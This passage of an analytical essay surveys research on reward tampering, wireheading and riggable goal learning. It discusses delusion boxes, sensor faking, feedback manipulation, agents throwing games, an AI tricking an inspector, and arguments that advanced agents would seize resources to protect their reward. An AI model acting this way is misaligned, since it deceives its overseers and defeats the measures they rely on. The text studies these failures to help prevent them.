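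For example, suppose the child asks the mother and hears "banker", which leaves the first two rows equally likely. The weight on the banker function is then the average of 3/2 and 1/2, which is 1, and the weight on the doctor function is the average of −1/2 and 1/2, which is 0. So the child learns the banker function, as it did under the original rule.

A reward function can have a weight of minus one half, even though a probability can't be negative. *Probabilities weights sums pretty much the same for reward* points out that an agent with nothing more to learn about its goal behaves the same way whether one half is the probability that a function is right or the weight that the function has in a sum. Still, the mixture in the first row would be hard to defend as what these parents want, because both recommend banking and the resulting goal also penalises success as a doctor. The table also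 isn't unique. Armstrong and colleagues note that one could instead use twice the banker function when both parents favour banking, twice the doctor function when both favour medicine, and zero when they disagree.

In other cases, the theorem needs environments that can't occur. Suppose the parents write down their answers before the child chooses a parent. Both answers are then revealed, but only the chosen parent's answer counts. The child therefore finds out which of the four environments it is in. If the mother wrote "banker" and the father wrote "doctor", the same environment must be paired with the banker function when the child chose the mother and with the doctor function when it chose the father. There is no second environment to average with, so the table above no longer works.

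The proof avoids this problem by adding twelve environments in which the child's choice changes what its parents have already written. All sixteen environments have the same probability, and the twelve impossible ones balance each other so that each observation is as likely as before. The child in this equivalent process therefore predicts its observations correctly while giving a total probability of three quarters to environments where its choice alters the past.

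A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* worried that if an agent can in fact influence its reward function but its prior rules this out, it may be making strange assumptions about the world that could make it unsafe or very inefficient. The commenter had looked for a small example to clarify this but hadn't found one. The theorem doesn't provide one, because its strange prior leads to the same predictions and the same best policy as an ordinary prior.

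### The chess player again

The theorem doesn't rule out manipulation, even though it seems to turn an unriggable process into one that the agent can't manipulate at all. Applying it to Armstrong and colleagues' own chess example, which they don't do, shows why.

Suppose a hidden fact settles in advance whether white or black should win, with equal chances for each. This fact and the agent's decision about the rule together determine how the coin will land.

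| Colour that ought to win | If the agent leaves the rule alone | If the agent inverts the rule |
|---|---|---|
| white | heads, so it plays white | tails, so it plays black |
| black | tails, so it plays black | heads, so it plays white |

The coin still lands heads half the time after either decision, and each combination of a decision and a coin result leads to the same reward function as in the original game. For example, if the agent has inverted the rule and sees heads, it gets the black function. But the process is now uninfluenceable, because the agent only discovers which colour should win.

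The agent will nevertheless invert the rule and lose on purpose. Inverting the rule ensures that it plays the side that ought to lose, so it can make the right colour win by playing badly. Under this description, the agent has learned a fact about the world and found the easiest way to act on it, without manipulating anything.

This result was inevitable because the theorem preserves the average reward function after every complete history, and therefore the best policy. So if a designer proves that a process is unriggable, the theorem adds no protection against an agent that throws the game. Throwing the game is wrong because the designer wanted the agent to win with whichever side it was given, and the hidden fact in the equivalent process is unrelated to that.

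### Asking the nearer parent

A third experiment on the small grid also shows that what an agent learns from a process can differ from what the designer wanted. Armstrong and colleagues gave the agent independent parents and again compared the standard agent with one that follows the mother's answer, which counts as correct.

The standard agent learns to ask the father because he is closer. It can visit him and reach the money or the stethoscope in three turns, for a penalty of 0.3 points. Half the time he says "banker" and the agent gets 9.7 points, and half the time he says "doctor" and it gets 0.7, for an average of 5.2. The comparison agent has to walk to the mother, which takes five turns, so it gets 9.5 or 0.5 points, for an average of 5.0.

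The standard agent therefore does better by its own measure, but it cannot infer the mother's answer from the father's. When the parents agree, which happens half the time, its average of 5.2 is also its true average. When they disagree, it goes to the wrong object and scores −0.3 under the mother's choice of reward function. Its true average overall is 2.45, so it gives up 2.55 points of true reward for a nominal gain of 0.2.

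This agent gains nothing from hearing one answer rather than the other. It takes the shortest route to any answer its learning process will accept, like an agent that picks its goal at random because the human is slow. When Armstrong and colleagues made the parents always agree, both agents learned to ask the father and got 5.2. The standard agent behaves the same way and expects the same reward in both set-ups, but the reward is genuine only if the father's answer carries information about the mother's.

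The figure of 2.45 also depends on treating the mother's answer as correct. If the designers had been happy with advice from either parent, going to the nearer one would have been sensible. The experiment shows the harm an influenceable process can do once someone has decided, on grounds outside the mathematics, what the agent should be learning about.

### Which fact should the agent learn?

It isn't obvious that a suitable fact about what people value exists when an agent starts learning their values. Commenters on *Uninfluenceable learning agents* disagreed about this. One thought that many narrow values, such as whether a person is having a nice time at the moment, plausibly exist at that point. But views about how the universe should be in the long run probably don't exist in enough detail to act on, and people would have to work them out through long reflection. Another commenter replied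 that these values are already implicit in the algorithm a person's brain is running, and asked why anyone should care now about how the reflection turns out if the values appear only at the end of it.

A designer can't make an agent learn people's long-term values in an uninfluenceable way just by pointing it at those values if the first commenter is right, because the table would have nothing definite to refer to. If the second is right, the fact exists, but the designer still has to specify how to infer it from a brain or from behaviour. The second commenter conceded that one can interpret a single algorithm as pursuing incompatible goals, and hoped that preferring simpler explanations would identify the right one.

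Even when there is a definite fact to learn, an uninfluenceable learning process may learn the wrong one. In *Reward function learning*, a robot can ask either an adult or an infant, who answers at random, whether to cook or wash. If it adopts the first answer it gets, its learning process is influenceable, like that of the child with independent parents. The rule "do what the adult says" makes the process uninfluenceable, and the robot will ask the adult. But the rule "do what the infant says" also makes it uninfluenceable, because what the infant would answer is also a fact about the environment, and the robot can find it out without changing it.

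The robot could also learn what the adult wants and do the opposite. Swapping cooking and washing throughout the table gives another fixed table, so the formula still holds. A process that never learns anything is also uninfluenceable, because its table has the same entries for every environment. For example, a process could be certain from the start that the robot should make people smile, and remain certain whatever the robot does to them.

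## Is controlling one's own observations reward tampering?

An agent whose goal is permanently fixed has no learning process to rig, but it can still earn reward without doing its job. The kitchen robot's reward function scores pictures of the table. If the robot tapes a photograph of a clean table over its lens, every later picture will score well, even if crumbs remain on the table. Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning don't prevent this, because they restrict which reward function the agent ends up with, and the photograph changes that function's input.

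Forbidding the robot to control what it sees would stop it from cleaning, because wiping the table changes the next picture. Turning the camera, switching on a lamp or walking round to the other side also changes the picture, and these actions can help the robot do its job better. For example, it might turn its camera to look for crumbs behind the fruit bowl. Some further condition has to distinguish turning the camera for this purpose from holding a photograph of a clean table in front of it.

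### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the extreme case of an agent with complete control over its inputs. They imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. Each action has two parts. One acts on the world as usual, and the other is a program $d_t$ that the box applies to whatever the world sends back. If the world sends $o^e_t$, the agent observes

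$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The program initially passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau consider which of four idealised agents, each with a different aim, would change the program.

A reinforcement learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. If the box exists, the agent can program it to replace that reward with 1 and leave the rest of the observation unchanged. An agent that expects a reward of $\bar r$ without the box will use it once it considers the box's existence more probable than $1/(2-\bar r)$, if not sooner. For an agent that expects a reward of 0.5, that threshold is two thirds.

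A goal-seeking agent gets a single point when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the point's value. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to reach the goal without faking anything, but three observations faked with the box would satisfy its definition of success. By Ring and Orseau's formula, the agent will use the box if it sees more than a 1/128 chance that the box exists, so a 1% chance is enough. A prediction-seeking agent, which gets a point for each observation it predicts correctly, will program the box to send something predictable, such as an endless series of blank pictures.

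The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. The box only returns what the agent has programmed it to return, so its output contains no information about the world behind it. The agent would stop learning if it kept using the box, so it won't use it consistently. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that plans with full knowledge of its environment, and they expect similar behavior from a version that has to learn about its environment. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. However, it would be a poor cleaner, because it would have no reason to wipe a table once it could learn nothing more from the table.

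An agent can modify its inputs through the delusion box without deceiving itself, for example by programming the box to sharpen a blurred picture. The reinforcement learning agent can also cheat by falsifying only its reward while still seeing everything else clearly, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations of the world. Ring and Orseau argue that if the world can overwrite the reinforcement learning agent's code, the agent will behave as if survival were its only goal, since losing its code is the only thing that could end its run of perfect rewards.

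### Scoring the world instead of the picture

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard traced the problem to utility functions that score observations. (A utility function, like a reward function, assigns numbers to outcomes.) He proposed that an agent should learn a model of its environment and score the world as the model describes it. If the kitchen robot's model includes both the crumbs and the camera, the robot will predict that putting a photograph over the lens would change the picture but leave the crumbs where they are, so it has nothing to gain by doing that.

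Hibbard took the idea from human motivation. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he observes that what he sees in a film updates his model of a make-believe world but not his model of the real one. He also says he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because his model predicts that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his family, which he cares about now.

The agent still depends on its observations, because it infers the model from them. A model-based utility function is therefore a function of the whole history, like the reward functions in Armstrong's framework. It differs in that the agent uses the history to interpret each observation. A picture of a clean table is normally evidence of a clean table, but it is very weak evidence if the robot has just taped something to its lens.

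This only works if the model is accurate. Hibbard gives the example of a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. He argues that agents with inaccurate models will fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading. That seems right for random mistakes. But a planning agent searches for the actions that score highest under its model, so it will tend to find mistakes that make an action look better than it is. For example, if the robot's model treats crumbs under a tablecloth as gone, the robot will keep covering crumbs with the tablecloth.

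In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out that the designer also has to write the utility function in terms of the agent's internal description of the world. The designer may be unable to read that description if it is inside a neural network. Even a function that scores the state of the world can encourage delusion, because the agent's sensor is part of the world. For example, an agent that values states in which its sensor reads 1 will jam the sensor at 1.

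### Learning a goal from a signal the agent can fake

Everitt and Hutter wanted an agent that could learn its utility function instead of relying on a designer to write it. In their method, value reinforcement learning, the agent treats the reward as evidence about which utility function is right. In their chess example, a judge looks at the board and issues an inner reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a neutral result and −1 for a loss. The agent receives only an observed reward, which may differ from the inner reward if the agent has interfered with its sensor.

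Suppose the agent can bring about either a neutral result or a loss, and it considers two utility functions. Both assign 0 to the neutral result. The true one assigns −1 to a loss, and the false one assigns 1. The agent considers the true function twice as probable as the false one. If it loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, it will observe a reward of 1 after a loss, which is impossible under the true function. By its rule of inference, it then becomes certain of the false function, under which a loss is worth 1. Since the neutral result is worth only 0, the agent chooses to lose. In general, without some further restriction, this kind of agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does.

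Agents that learn from demonstrations have the same problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches what a person does and infers what the person wants, so the person's actions take the place of the reward. A robot learning how clean a table should be could play itself a recording of somebody giving a table one quick wipe. In a related method, the agent asks a person what to do, and it could falsify the answer. In each case, the agent changes its evidence to point to a goal that is easier to satisfy.

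To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter compare two predictions. Let $B(r \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, taking into account anything it has done to its sensor. Let $C(r \mid s)$ be the probability that the right utility function gives state $s$ the value $r$, according to the agent's current beliefs about that function. The agent may take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to,

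$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward $r$. If the agent loses and jams its sensor at 1, $B$ gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, while $C$ gives it only one third, so the rule forbids the action. The agent may still lose with its sensor intact, but that is worth $\frac{2}{3}(-1) + \frac{1}{3}(1) = -\frac{1}{3}$, so it prefers the neutral result.

Under this rule, the agent's beliefs about its utility function obey conservation of expected evidence, as the physician's estimate did. In Everitt and Hutter's comparison, checking a fridge for milk is consistent with this principle, but holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes while you look is self-delusion.

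The toy model used to test the rule had 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor conditions. The ordinary agent always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the maximum reward. The restricted agent chose among permitted actions, which under most settings all led to states with a working sensor. The theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

The rule doesn't guarantee a working sensor. In the neutral position both utility functions give 0, so an agent that jammed its sensor at 0 would pass the test. Everitt and Hutter accept this because the agent would gain nothing by jamming it. The rule also requires the agent's beliefs about utility to match what an intact sensor would show, and the agent can't get such beliefs from a sensor that might be faulty. Everitt and Hutter suggest that designers identify a few states in which the sensor certainly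 works. In the toy model, with ten utility functions and seven levels of reward, two such states were enough.

### Three paths to an unearned reward

An agent can interfere with its objective as well as its sensor. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) describe tampering as changing the objective to fit the world, rather than acting on the world to meet the objective, which is the normal way to earn reward. They distinguish tampering from gaming, which leaves the objective unchanged.

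A causal graph can represent each kind of tampering, with special symbols for the agent's decisions and rewards. If a chain of arrows runs from an action through some variable to a reward, the agent may have a reason to control that variable. If the variable affects the reward only through the agent's later decisions, it matters to the agent only as a source of information.

In the running example, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

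In reward function tampering, the agent's action changes the reward function, which in turn changes the reward. Everitt and Hutter make this possible by placing the function's weights for diamonds and rocks on squares of the grid. The weights start at +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, and each changes sign when the agent stands on its square. The agent does best by changing the rock weight to +1 and filling the goal area with everything it can find. One diamond and three rocks, which would have scored −2 under the original function, now score 4.

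Feedback tampering can occur when people keep updating the reward function while the agent acts. The agent's actions can then affect people's feedback, which changes the learned reward function and therefore the reward. The agent might stop the user from giving feedback while it exploits a flaw, or manipulate the user into giving feedback that raises its reward. On the grid, an expert and a fool can both give feedback. If the learning rule treats them as equally credible, the agent may ask both and average their answers.

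In observation tampering, the agent's action changes how its observations depend on the world, which changes the observation and then the reward. In this example, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. By visiting a special square, it can add a fake diamond that stays in its view as it moves around. It gets the most reward by filling all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. It then can't see anything real, which is a drawback if it needs to see for other purposes. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could falsify that camera's view and keep its own view clear.

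The 2021 revision of the paper, which Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna co-wrote, treats feedback tampering as a form of reward function tampering and adds a definition of observation tampering. An agent tampers with its observations if it changes the relationship between them and the task-relevant features "beyond its intended range of variation". Turning its head also changes this relationship, but it doesn't count as tampering because the designers expected the agent to do it.

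The definition has to refer to features that matter for the task. A camera with a photograph in front of it still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relationship to the crumbs has changed but its relationship to the world as a whole hasn't. Someone also has to specify the intended range, because the causal graph doesn't include it. The proper way to earn reward on the grid is also a path from an action to an observation to a reward, but it goes through the positions of the real diamonds.

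The revision also describes observation tampering as a kind of gaming, because the reward function stays the same and only its input is false. So whether taping a photograph to the lens counts as reward *tampering* depends partly on whether the camera is part of the process that produces the reward. For the kitchen robot it clearly is, since the table can affect the reward only through the pictures. In other cases of gaming, such as the boat race, the observations are accurate.

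Hibbard's approach can work on this grid, according to the revision. The agent starts with a clear view, and adding a fifth fake object removes all the fakes, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps a model predict future observations. The reward function still has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may be able to earn reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

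### Does the reward stand for the world or for itself?

Model-based utility and value reinforcement learning both require the agent to treat its observations as reports about something else. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent can't learn from its observations that it should treat them this way. Suppose people show the kitchen robot a 1 when they are satisfied with the table and a 0 when they aren't, and the robot reads the number with a camera. The robot has to infer what earns a 1. It might hypothesize that the table has to be clean, or that the camera has to read a 1. As long as the robot doesn't interfere, both hypotheses fit everything it has seen. In the paper's terms, the robot can't separate the message from its referent, the thing the message is about.

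The robot could test the two hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the table is dirty. The camera then reads 1. If the robot's training records that reading as its reward, the experiment rules out the clean-table hypothesis but not the camera hypothesis. No experiment can rule out the camera hypothesis instead, because the robot learns about every reward through a reading.

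Cohen and colleagues' conclusion assumes an advanced agent that has learned its goal and is planning in an unknown environment. The agent must also think of the camera hypothesis, not start out strongly biased against it, and see the value of finding out which hypothesis is right. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a popular summary of the paper, lists two more assumptions. The agent must lose little by running the experiment, and an agent with enough different actions available can probably interfere unless someone can show in theory that interfering is impossible.

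The last assumption is plausible for a robot with hands but fails for a program that can only choose legal chess moves. The assumption about bias matters more than it may seem. Suppose that honest cleaning earns a 1 with 90% probability, and that the robot is 99% sure of the clean-table hypothesis. Leaving the table dirty and faking the number is worth only 0.01, compared with 0.9 for cleaning. But if the robot cleans the table and also fixes the reading at 1, that is worth $0.99 \times 0.9 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.901$. So even a slight suspicion that the camera hypothesis is true gives the robot some reason to interfere. A little effort or risk would be enough to deter it, unless an experiment had already made that hypothesis more probable.

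In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter go much further, concluding that the agent would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth because it could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. This conclusion requires two assumptions that the argument about message and referent does not: that an agent can gain that much power, and that advanced agents would beat humans in a direct contest.

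One objection, which comes up in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, is that a trained system may not pursue reward. Training uses reward to change the system, but the resulting system may just have habits that earned reward during training, without any hypothesis about where reward comes from. The argument would still apply to an agent that plans with such hypotheses, but someone would have to show that training produces such an agent.

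Another reply is that the agent doesn't have to treat the reading as its reward. In slides for a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx proposes that reward signals should inform an agent about value without constituting it. An agent built this way would conclude from the sheet of paper that the camera had stopped providing information, and it would learn nothing about its goal from the experiment.

But the agent would need to know how its signals relate to what they represent, and it can't always learn this. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* points out that when reward depends on a state the agent can't perceive, the problem is in general unlearnable, even under assumptions that rule out irreversible mistakes. Designers therefore have to supply some of this knowledge, as Everitt and Hutter do when they identify states in which the sensor certainly works. Cohen and colleagues argue that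 there are limits to what an agent can learn from its reward alone, but their argument doesn't rule out designers building in more knowledge.

### When an observation stops being a report

The best available condition is that an agent tampers with an observation when its action stops the observation from depending on what the designers meant it to measure. We can check this by imagining that the measured fact had been different and asking whether the observation would have changed too. If a robot wipes a table, its camera will still show any new crumbs, and switching on a lamp will make them clearer. If the robot covers the lens with a photograph of a clean table, the camera won't show new crumbs. It won't show crumbs under a tablecloth either, so the robot can tamper with the observation without touching its camera.

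The link can also break without any loss of information. A sensor that swaps 1 and −1 still distinguishes wins from losses, but a reward function that uses those readings unchanged will reward losing. The link therefore includes how the designers interpret the signal.

Whether breaking the link matters depends on how the observation is used. A robot can harmlessly point its camera at the ceiling to navigate, even though no crumb could change that picture. But if its reward depends on how few crumbs appear in the latest picture, the same movement earns it the maximum reward even if the table is dirty. Accidents can also break the link. Everitt and Hutter distinguish tampering from accidents and user corrections by what initiated the change and whom it benefits. If a robot accidentally splashes soup on its lens and this raises its reward, it may learn to do it again.

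The password bot is harder to judge. If the owners meant the typed word to show who knows the password, the link is intact even after the bot has told everyone, so the bot has not tampered with its observations. If they meant it to show whom they had authorised, the bot broke the link when it sent its message.

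## Is rigging a form of wireheading?

In 2018, Armstrong used the password bot to argue that rigging is a form of wireheading, and that AI systems that learn their values are particularly vulnerable to it. He didn't define wireheading until *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), so the version of the argument below uses that definition.

1. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards a goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that people use to measure the goal, and the channel then fails to measure it.
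2. When an agent learns its reward function from feedback, the feedback is a narrow channel that people use to measure a goal, namely what they want from the agent.
3. An agent that rigs its learning manipulates this feedback instead of moving towards the goal.
4. After the manipulation, the feedback fails to measure the goal.
5. Therefore, an agent that rigs its learning is wireheading.

### A machine for raising air pressure

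Armstrong tests the definition on an AI system that controls the weather and gets reward for increasing air pressure. The system could rewrite its internal reward counter, change the signal on the wire leading to the counter, or threaten the people who decide what signal to send. It could also take over all the world's barometers and set them to show high pressure, or build a small dome around each barometer and pump in extra air. Armstrong considers all of these clear cases of wireheading, because the counter, the wire, the people's statements, the barometers and the air in the domes are all tiny compared with the atmosphere.

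If the system filled the atmosphere with carbon dioxide instead, the pressure really would rise. This would be terrible for people who only wanted better weather, but Armstrong doesn't count it as wireheading because the system would have changed the world on the same scale as its goal. He says the same about a single dome around the whole planet.

The small domes could grow and merge until they covered the planet, so the answer must be unclear for some sizes. One commenter objected that there is no reasonably simple goal between one that leads an agent to build small domes and one that leads it to build a single large dome. That may be true of the agents people are likely to build, but it doesn't settle how to classify a dome of intermediate size, such as one covering Belgium.

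The word "narrow" distinguishes wireheading from other ways of exploiting a poor measure. The general problem is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when somebody optimises for it. Armstrong treats all wireheading as an example of this law, but thinks the law also covers cases that aren't wireheading. For instance, a school that teaches to the test drills pupils in skills and facts, which teachers would do to some extent anyway, so except in extreme cases it hasn't taken control of a narrow channel.

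He is less sure about the program that circled one spot in a boat race to collect points. He leans towards saying it didn't wirehead, because steering a boat and hitting targets is nearly all the game involves. He would be more willing to call it wireheading if a program found a similar trick in SimCity, where the score reflects how well a player builds and runs a whole city.

He also rejects a broader definition, under which an agent wireheads whenever the utility it calculates from its model of the world diverges from the true utility. The carbon dioxide case could meet that definition if the agent's model left out what the air is made of.

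### Testing the argument on the password bot

The small domes most closely match the password bot. A barometer in a dome correctly shows the pressure around it, but that pressure is no longer evidence about the atmosphere. Likewise, a user who types "Fidelio" does know the password, but knowing it no longer shows that the owners authorised that user. The bot also broadcast the password when it could have looked for the ten authorised users, so it acted on the channel instead of moving towards the goal.

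It is harder to say whether the channel is narrow. One might hesitate, as Armstrong does over the boat race, because the bot's world contains little besides users, messages and doors. But the owners' goal depends on whom they decide to trust, and the bot did not change that decision. If it had persuaded them to open the secret sections to everybody, it would have changed who was entitled to enter. That would be more like the dome around the planet.

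So the argument works for the password bot if the owners wanted to admit the people they had authorised. But the premise that rigging manipulates the feedback isn't true of every riggable process. In one of the grid experiments, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent avoided that answer by asking neither of them. Its parents were still available and would have told it the right goal. The agent ignored the feedback channel rather than taking control of it. If "manipulate" were stretched to cover this, any agent that benefits from not asking a question would be wireheading.

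### When there is no fact to measure

The forum's owners had decided whom to authorise before the bot did anything. *Reward function learning* has a household version of this. It replaces the two levers that set the robot's goal with an owner, who waits in one of the rooms and has already decided whether the robot should cook or wash. The robot considers the two equally likely, so its best plan is to visit the owner first and then do the job the owner names. If the robot could trick the owner into saying "cook", the answer would no longer show what the owner had decided, so the trick would be wireheading for the same reason as with the password.

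Now suppose the owner hasn't thought about dinner. The robot asks, "Shall I make pizza?" and she says yes, but she would also have said yes to soup. The process is riggable, because the robot's choice of question changes which reward function it learns. But she had no wish about dinner before the robot asked, so the question can't have stopped her answer from measuring an existing wish.

The levers are an even plainer example of rigging without wireheading. The robot rigs its learning by pushing a lever, but the lever only sets the goal and doesn't measure anything. Pushing it would be wireheading only if the lever's position had indicated something else, for example if the owner set it each morning to the job she wanted done.

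Armstrong's own view of preferences suggests that such cases are common. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, he argues that observable facts about the world don't establish what people prefer, so the learning process has to supply the rule for inferring preferences from facts. An AI system has no access to a variable that contains people's "true" preference between cake and death, and he adds that such a variable is ill-defined and arguably doesn't exist. If he is right, designers will often have nothing independent to check people's answers against, and it is doubtful that the answers "measure" a goal at all.

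The argument could still work if the designer had a further goal, such as having the robot cook whatever the owner would enjoy most. The owner may have a favourite dish even if she has no plans for dinner. If the robot suggested only pizza because pizza is quick to make, her answer would be weak evidence of her favourite, and the robot would be wireheading relative to that further goal. But the definition of riggability doesn't include a further goal, and an agent can rig a process whose designers had none in mind.

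### Is changing the goal like faking the score?

In the usual examples of wireheading, an agent keeps the same reward function and gives itself a false reading. The kitchen robot with a photograph over its lens still has a function that scores pictures of the table. The child who asks its mother because she will say "banker" has changed which reward function it will have, without falsifying any reading. One commenter on *Defining AI wireheading* used the word only for changing the reward value directly, bypassing the function that turns experience into reward. Deliberately acquiring a taste for something changes that function, and the commenter counted this as a different failure.

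Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, also define wireheading for an agent with a fixed reward function, $\tilde R(o)$, which depends only on the observation $o$. Let $O(o \mid s', a)$ be the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. An action is "task-focused" if it affects the observation only through the state, so that

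$$O(o \mid s', a) = O(o \mid s')$$

An agent wireheads if it chooses an action in order to exploit its ability to affect the feedback it observes other than by doing the task. One example is a language model that writes an answer, grades it and receives the grade as its reward. It can write nonsense and still give itself full marks.

Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1, that some wireheading action is always available and always earns 1, and that task-focused actions earn at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is less than 1. Africa and Ting prove that the agent then does best by wireheading. Each task-focused step earns on average at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ less than wireheading would, and the agent can't make up the difference later, since no future is better than a reward of 1 at every step. If task-focused actions earn at most 0.8 on average, for example, the difference is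 at least 0.2 per step. The proof keeps the function $\tilde R$ fixed, so an agent that changes its own goal falls outside the definition.

Armstrong's framework suggests a reply. Its composite reward function, which weights each candidate reward function's score by the probability that the learning process gives it, is a fixed function of the history. For the child, it assigns 10 points to asking its mother and hearing "banker", and 1 point to asking its father and hearing "doctor". The child chooses the history with the higher score, as the robot does when it puts the photograph over its lens, so from the agent's point of view both are simply maximisation. Because one can't tell from the composite function whether the process is riggable, Armstrong and colleagues ask only whether a learning process is bad, not whether the agent's reward function or behaviour is flawed.

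This reply weakens the objection, but it doesn't establish that rigging is wireheading, because an honest agent, such as a robot that wipes the table, also chooses the history with the highest score. We can't tell wiping from cheating without knowing what the designers wanted to measure, and the agent's calculation doesn't contain that information. The 2021 revision of Everitt and Hutter's paper similarly argues that a standard description of an environment's states, actions and rewards isn't enough to determine whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. Somebody first has to say which part of the environment counts as the reward function and how it may properly change.

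The difference still matters when designers choose a remedy. A reward function that takes the whole history into account could, in principle, withhold reward from any robot that has covered its lens. According to the revision, this doesn't work in general against an agent that changes its reward function, because the original function can no longer penalise the agent once it has been replaced. This is a counterexample to the claim, made by one commenter on Armstrong's definition, that there is no purpose in separating wireheading from other kinds of reward hacking because the same remedies would work for all of them.

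### The inspector and the button

Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, imagines an AI system whose reward depends entirely on whether a person presses a button. The developers have invited her to help test the system by pressing the button if it seems to be behaving well. The system tricks her into pressing it, which looks like a clear case of wireheading.

But suppose she is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers want her to press the button so that she will go away. The same software behaves in the same way, and now it is doing what the developers want. Armstrong concludes that there is no natural category of wireheading, only wireheading relative to some goal. (Tricking an inspector may well be worse than wireheading, but that is a separate complaint.)

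Rigging can still be called wireheading even if the answer depends on a goal, because once the goal is fixed, the answer doesn't depend on who is judging. Whether a plant is a weed depends on what the gardener wants to grow, but a gardener who wants carrots can still be mistaken about which plants are weeds. Similarly, once the forum's owners have said that they want to admit the ten people they authorised, anyone can check that the password no longer identifies those people. If the owners only cared whether a user knew the password, the bot did what they wanted.

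The example is stronger evidence against the idea that rigging is *always* wireheading. Suppose pressing the button also determines which reward function the system learns. Whether the process is riggable depends on the learning process and on what the system believes and can do, not on why the developers invited the visitor. So the system rigs its learning by tricking her in both versions of the story, but wireheads only in the version where the developers wanted an honest test.

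In the comments, one reader proposed that an agent wireheads when it modifies itself to set its reward function to the maximum. Armstrong replied that one also has to assume that people don't actually want the function at its maximum. Another reader said that people who take heroin may see themselves as getting what they want, so they seem to be wireheading only to someone who judges them by a different goal. Armstrong mostly agreed, but said that he had a much milder addiction, to the news. He had done things that he knew, before, during and after, he didn't want to do, and a person in that position is wireheading by his own standards.

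### Gaming, tampering and other names

In a comment on *Defining AI wireheading*, Tom Everitt, first author of the reward tampering paper, said he had moved away from the term "wireheading". He preferred to divide reward hacking into gaming and tampering, and suggested that in these terms Armstrong's definition means "tampering with goal measurement".

The password bot is also hard to classify under this scheme. If the process that produces its reward consists only of the password check and the rule for awarding points, the bot left that process unchanged and exploited a badly written rule. If the process also includes keeping the password secret, the bot tampered with it.

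The 2021 revision of Everitt and Hutter's paper offers a test based on conditions that users rely on, under which they expect the reward function to match their intentions, at least eventually. An agent tampers with the function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. In the revision's version of the grid with rocks and diamonds, the agent starts with a function that wrongly rewards rocks, and it gets the right function if it visits the user. The conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't step on the squares that hold the function's settings, so an agent that just avoids the user is tampering. The agent that asked neither parent would also be tampering if its designers were relying on it to ask, as would the password bot if the owners were relying on it to keep the password secret.

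The revision uses "wireheading" for interfering with the program that computes the reward, or with that program's output, and treats feedback tampering as separate. Under this definition, rigging is related to wireheading but isn't a form of it, so Armstrong's claim is false. But the disagreement is only about the word, since Everitt and his co-authors worry about the same behaviour.

Researchers still use the terms in different ways. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) keeps the distinction between tampering with a reward function and tampering with its inputs. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* notes that people call several subtly different things "wireheading", and lists specification gaming and input tampering separately. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) uses the word for agents that could fill their own satiation signal (a reward for having their needs met) and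 relieved those needs without solving their task.

### Translating between the two frameworks

The mathematical ideas behind rigging and wireheading are related, despite the different names. Armstrong and colleagues call riggability "akin to" a feedback tampering incentive, and in 2020 Armstrong worked out how to translate between his framework and Everitt and Hutter's. Everitt and Hutter's framework splits each observation into a state, which the reward function scores, and data, from which the agent infers the reward function. For the kitchen robot, the pictures of the table would be states and the owner's remarks would be data. In Armstrong's framework, the history serves both purposes.

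| | Everitt and Hutter's framework | Armstrong's framework |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward function scores | the states so far | the history |
| What the agent learns its goal from | the data so far | the history |
| How it gets from one to the other | a fixed rule for inferring reward functions from data | the learning process |
| What lies outside the agent | the environment, and the user's true reward function | the environment |

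To make the two compatible, Armstrong let reward functions and learning processes apply to partial histories as well as complete ones. He could then treat the user's true reward function as part of the environment, because the agent never sees it and it affects only the data.

When the learning process is uninfluenceable, the two frameworks look even more alike. Armstrong's environment and his table assigning reward functions to environments together play the same role as Everitt and Hutter's environment and the user's true reward function. But the individual parts don't correspond, because Armstrong's environment includes the facts about the user and so contains more information than Everitt and Hutter's, while his table contains less than the user's true reward function.

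Even with this translation, "riggable" doesn't mean quite the same as "gives the agent an incentive to tamper with feedback". A process can be riggable even when the agent has nothing to gain from rigging it. If the stethoscope on the grid were worth as much as the money, the agent could still choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask, but both goals would give it the same reward. Tampering also requires the agent to break a condition the user relies on, and the definition of riggability includes no such condition.

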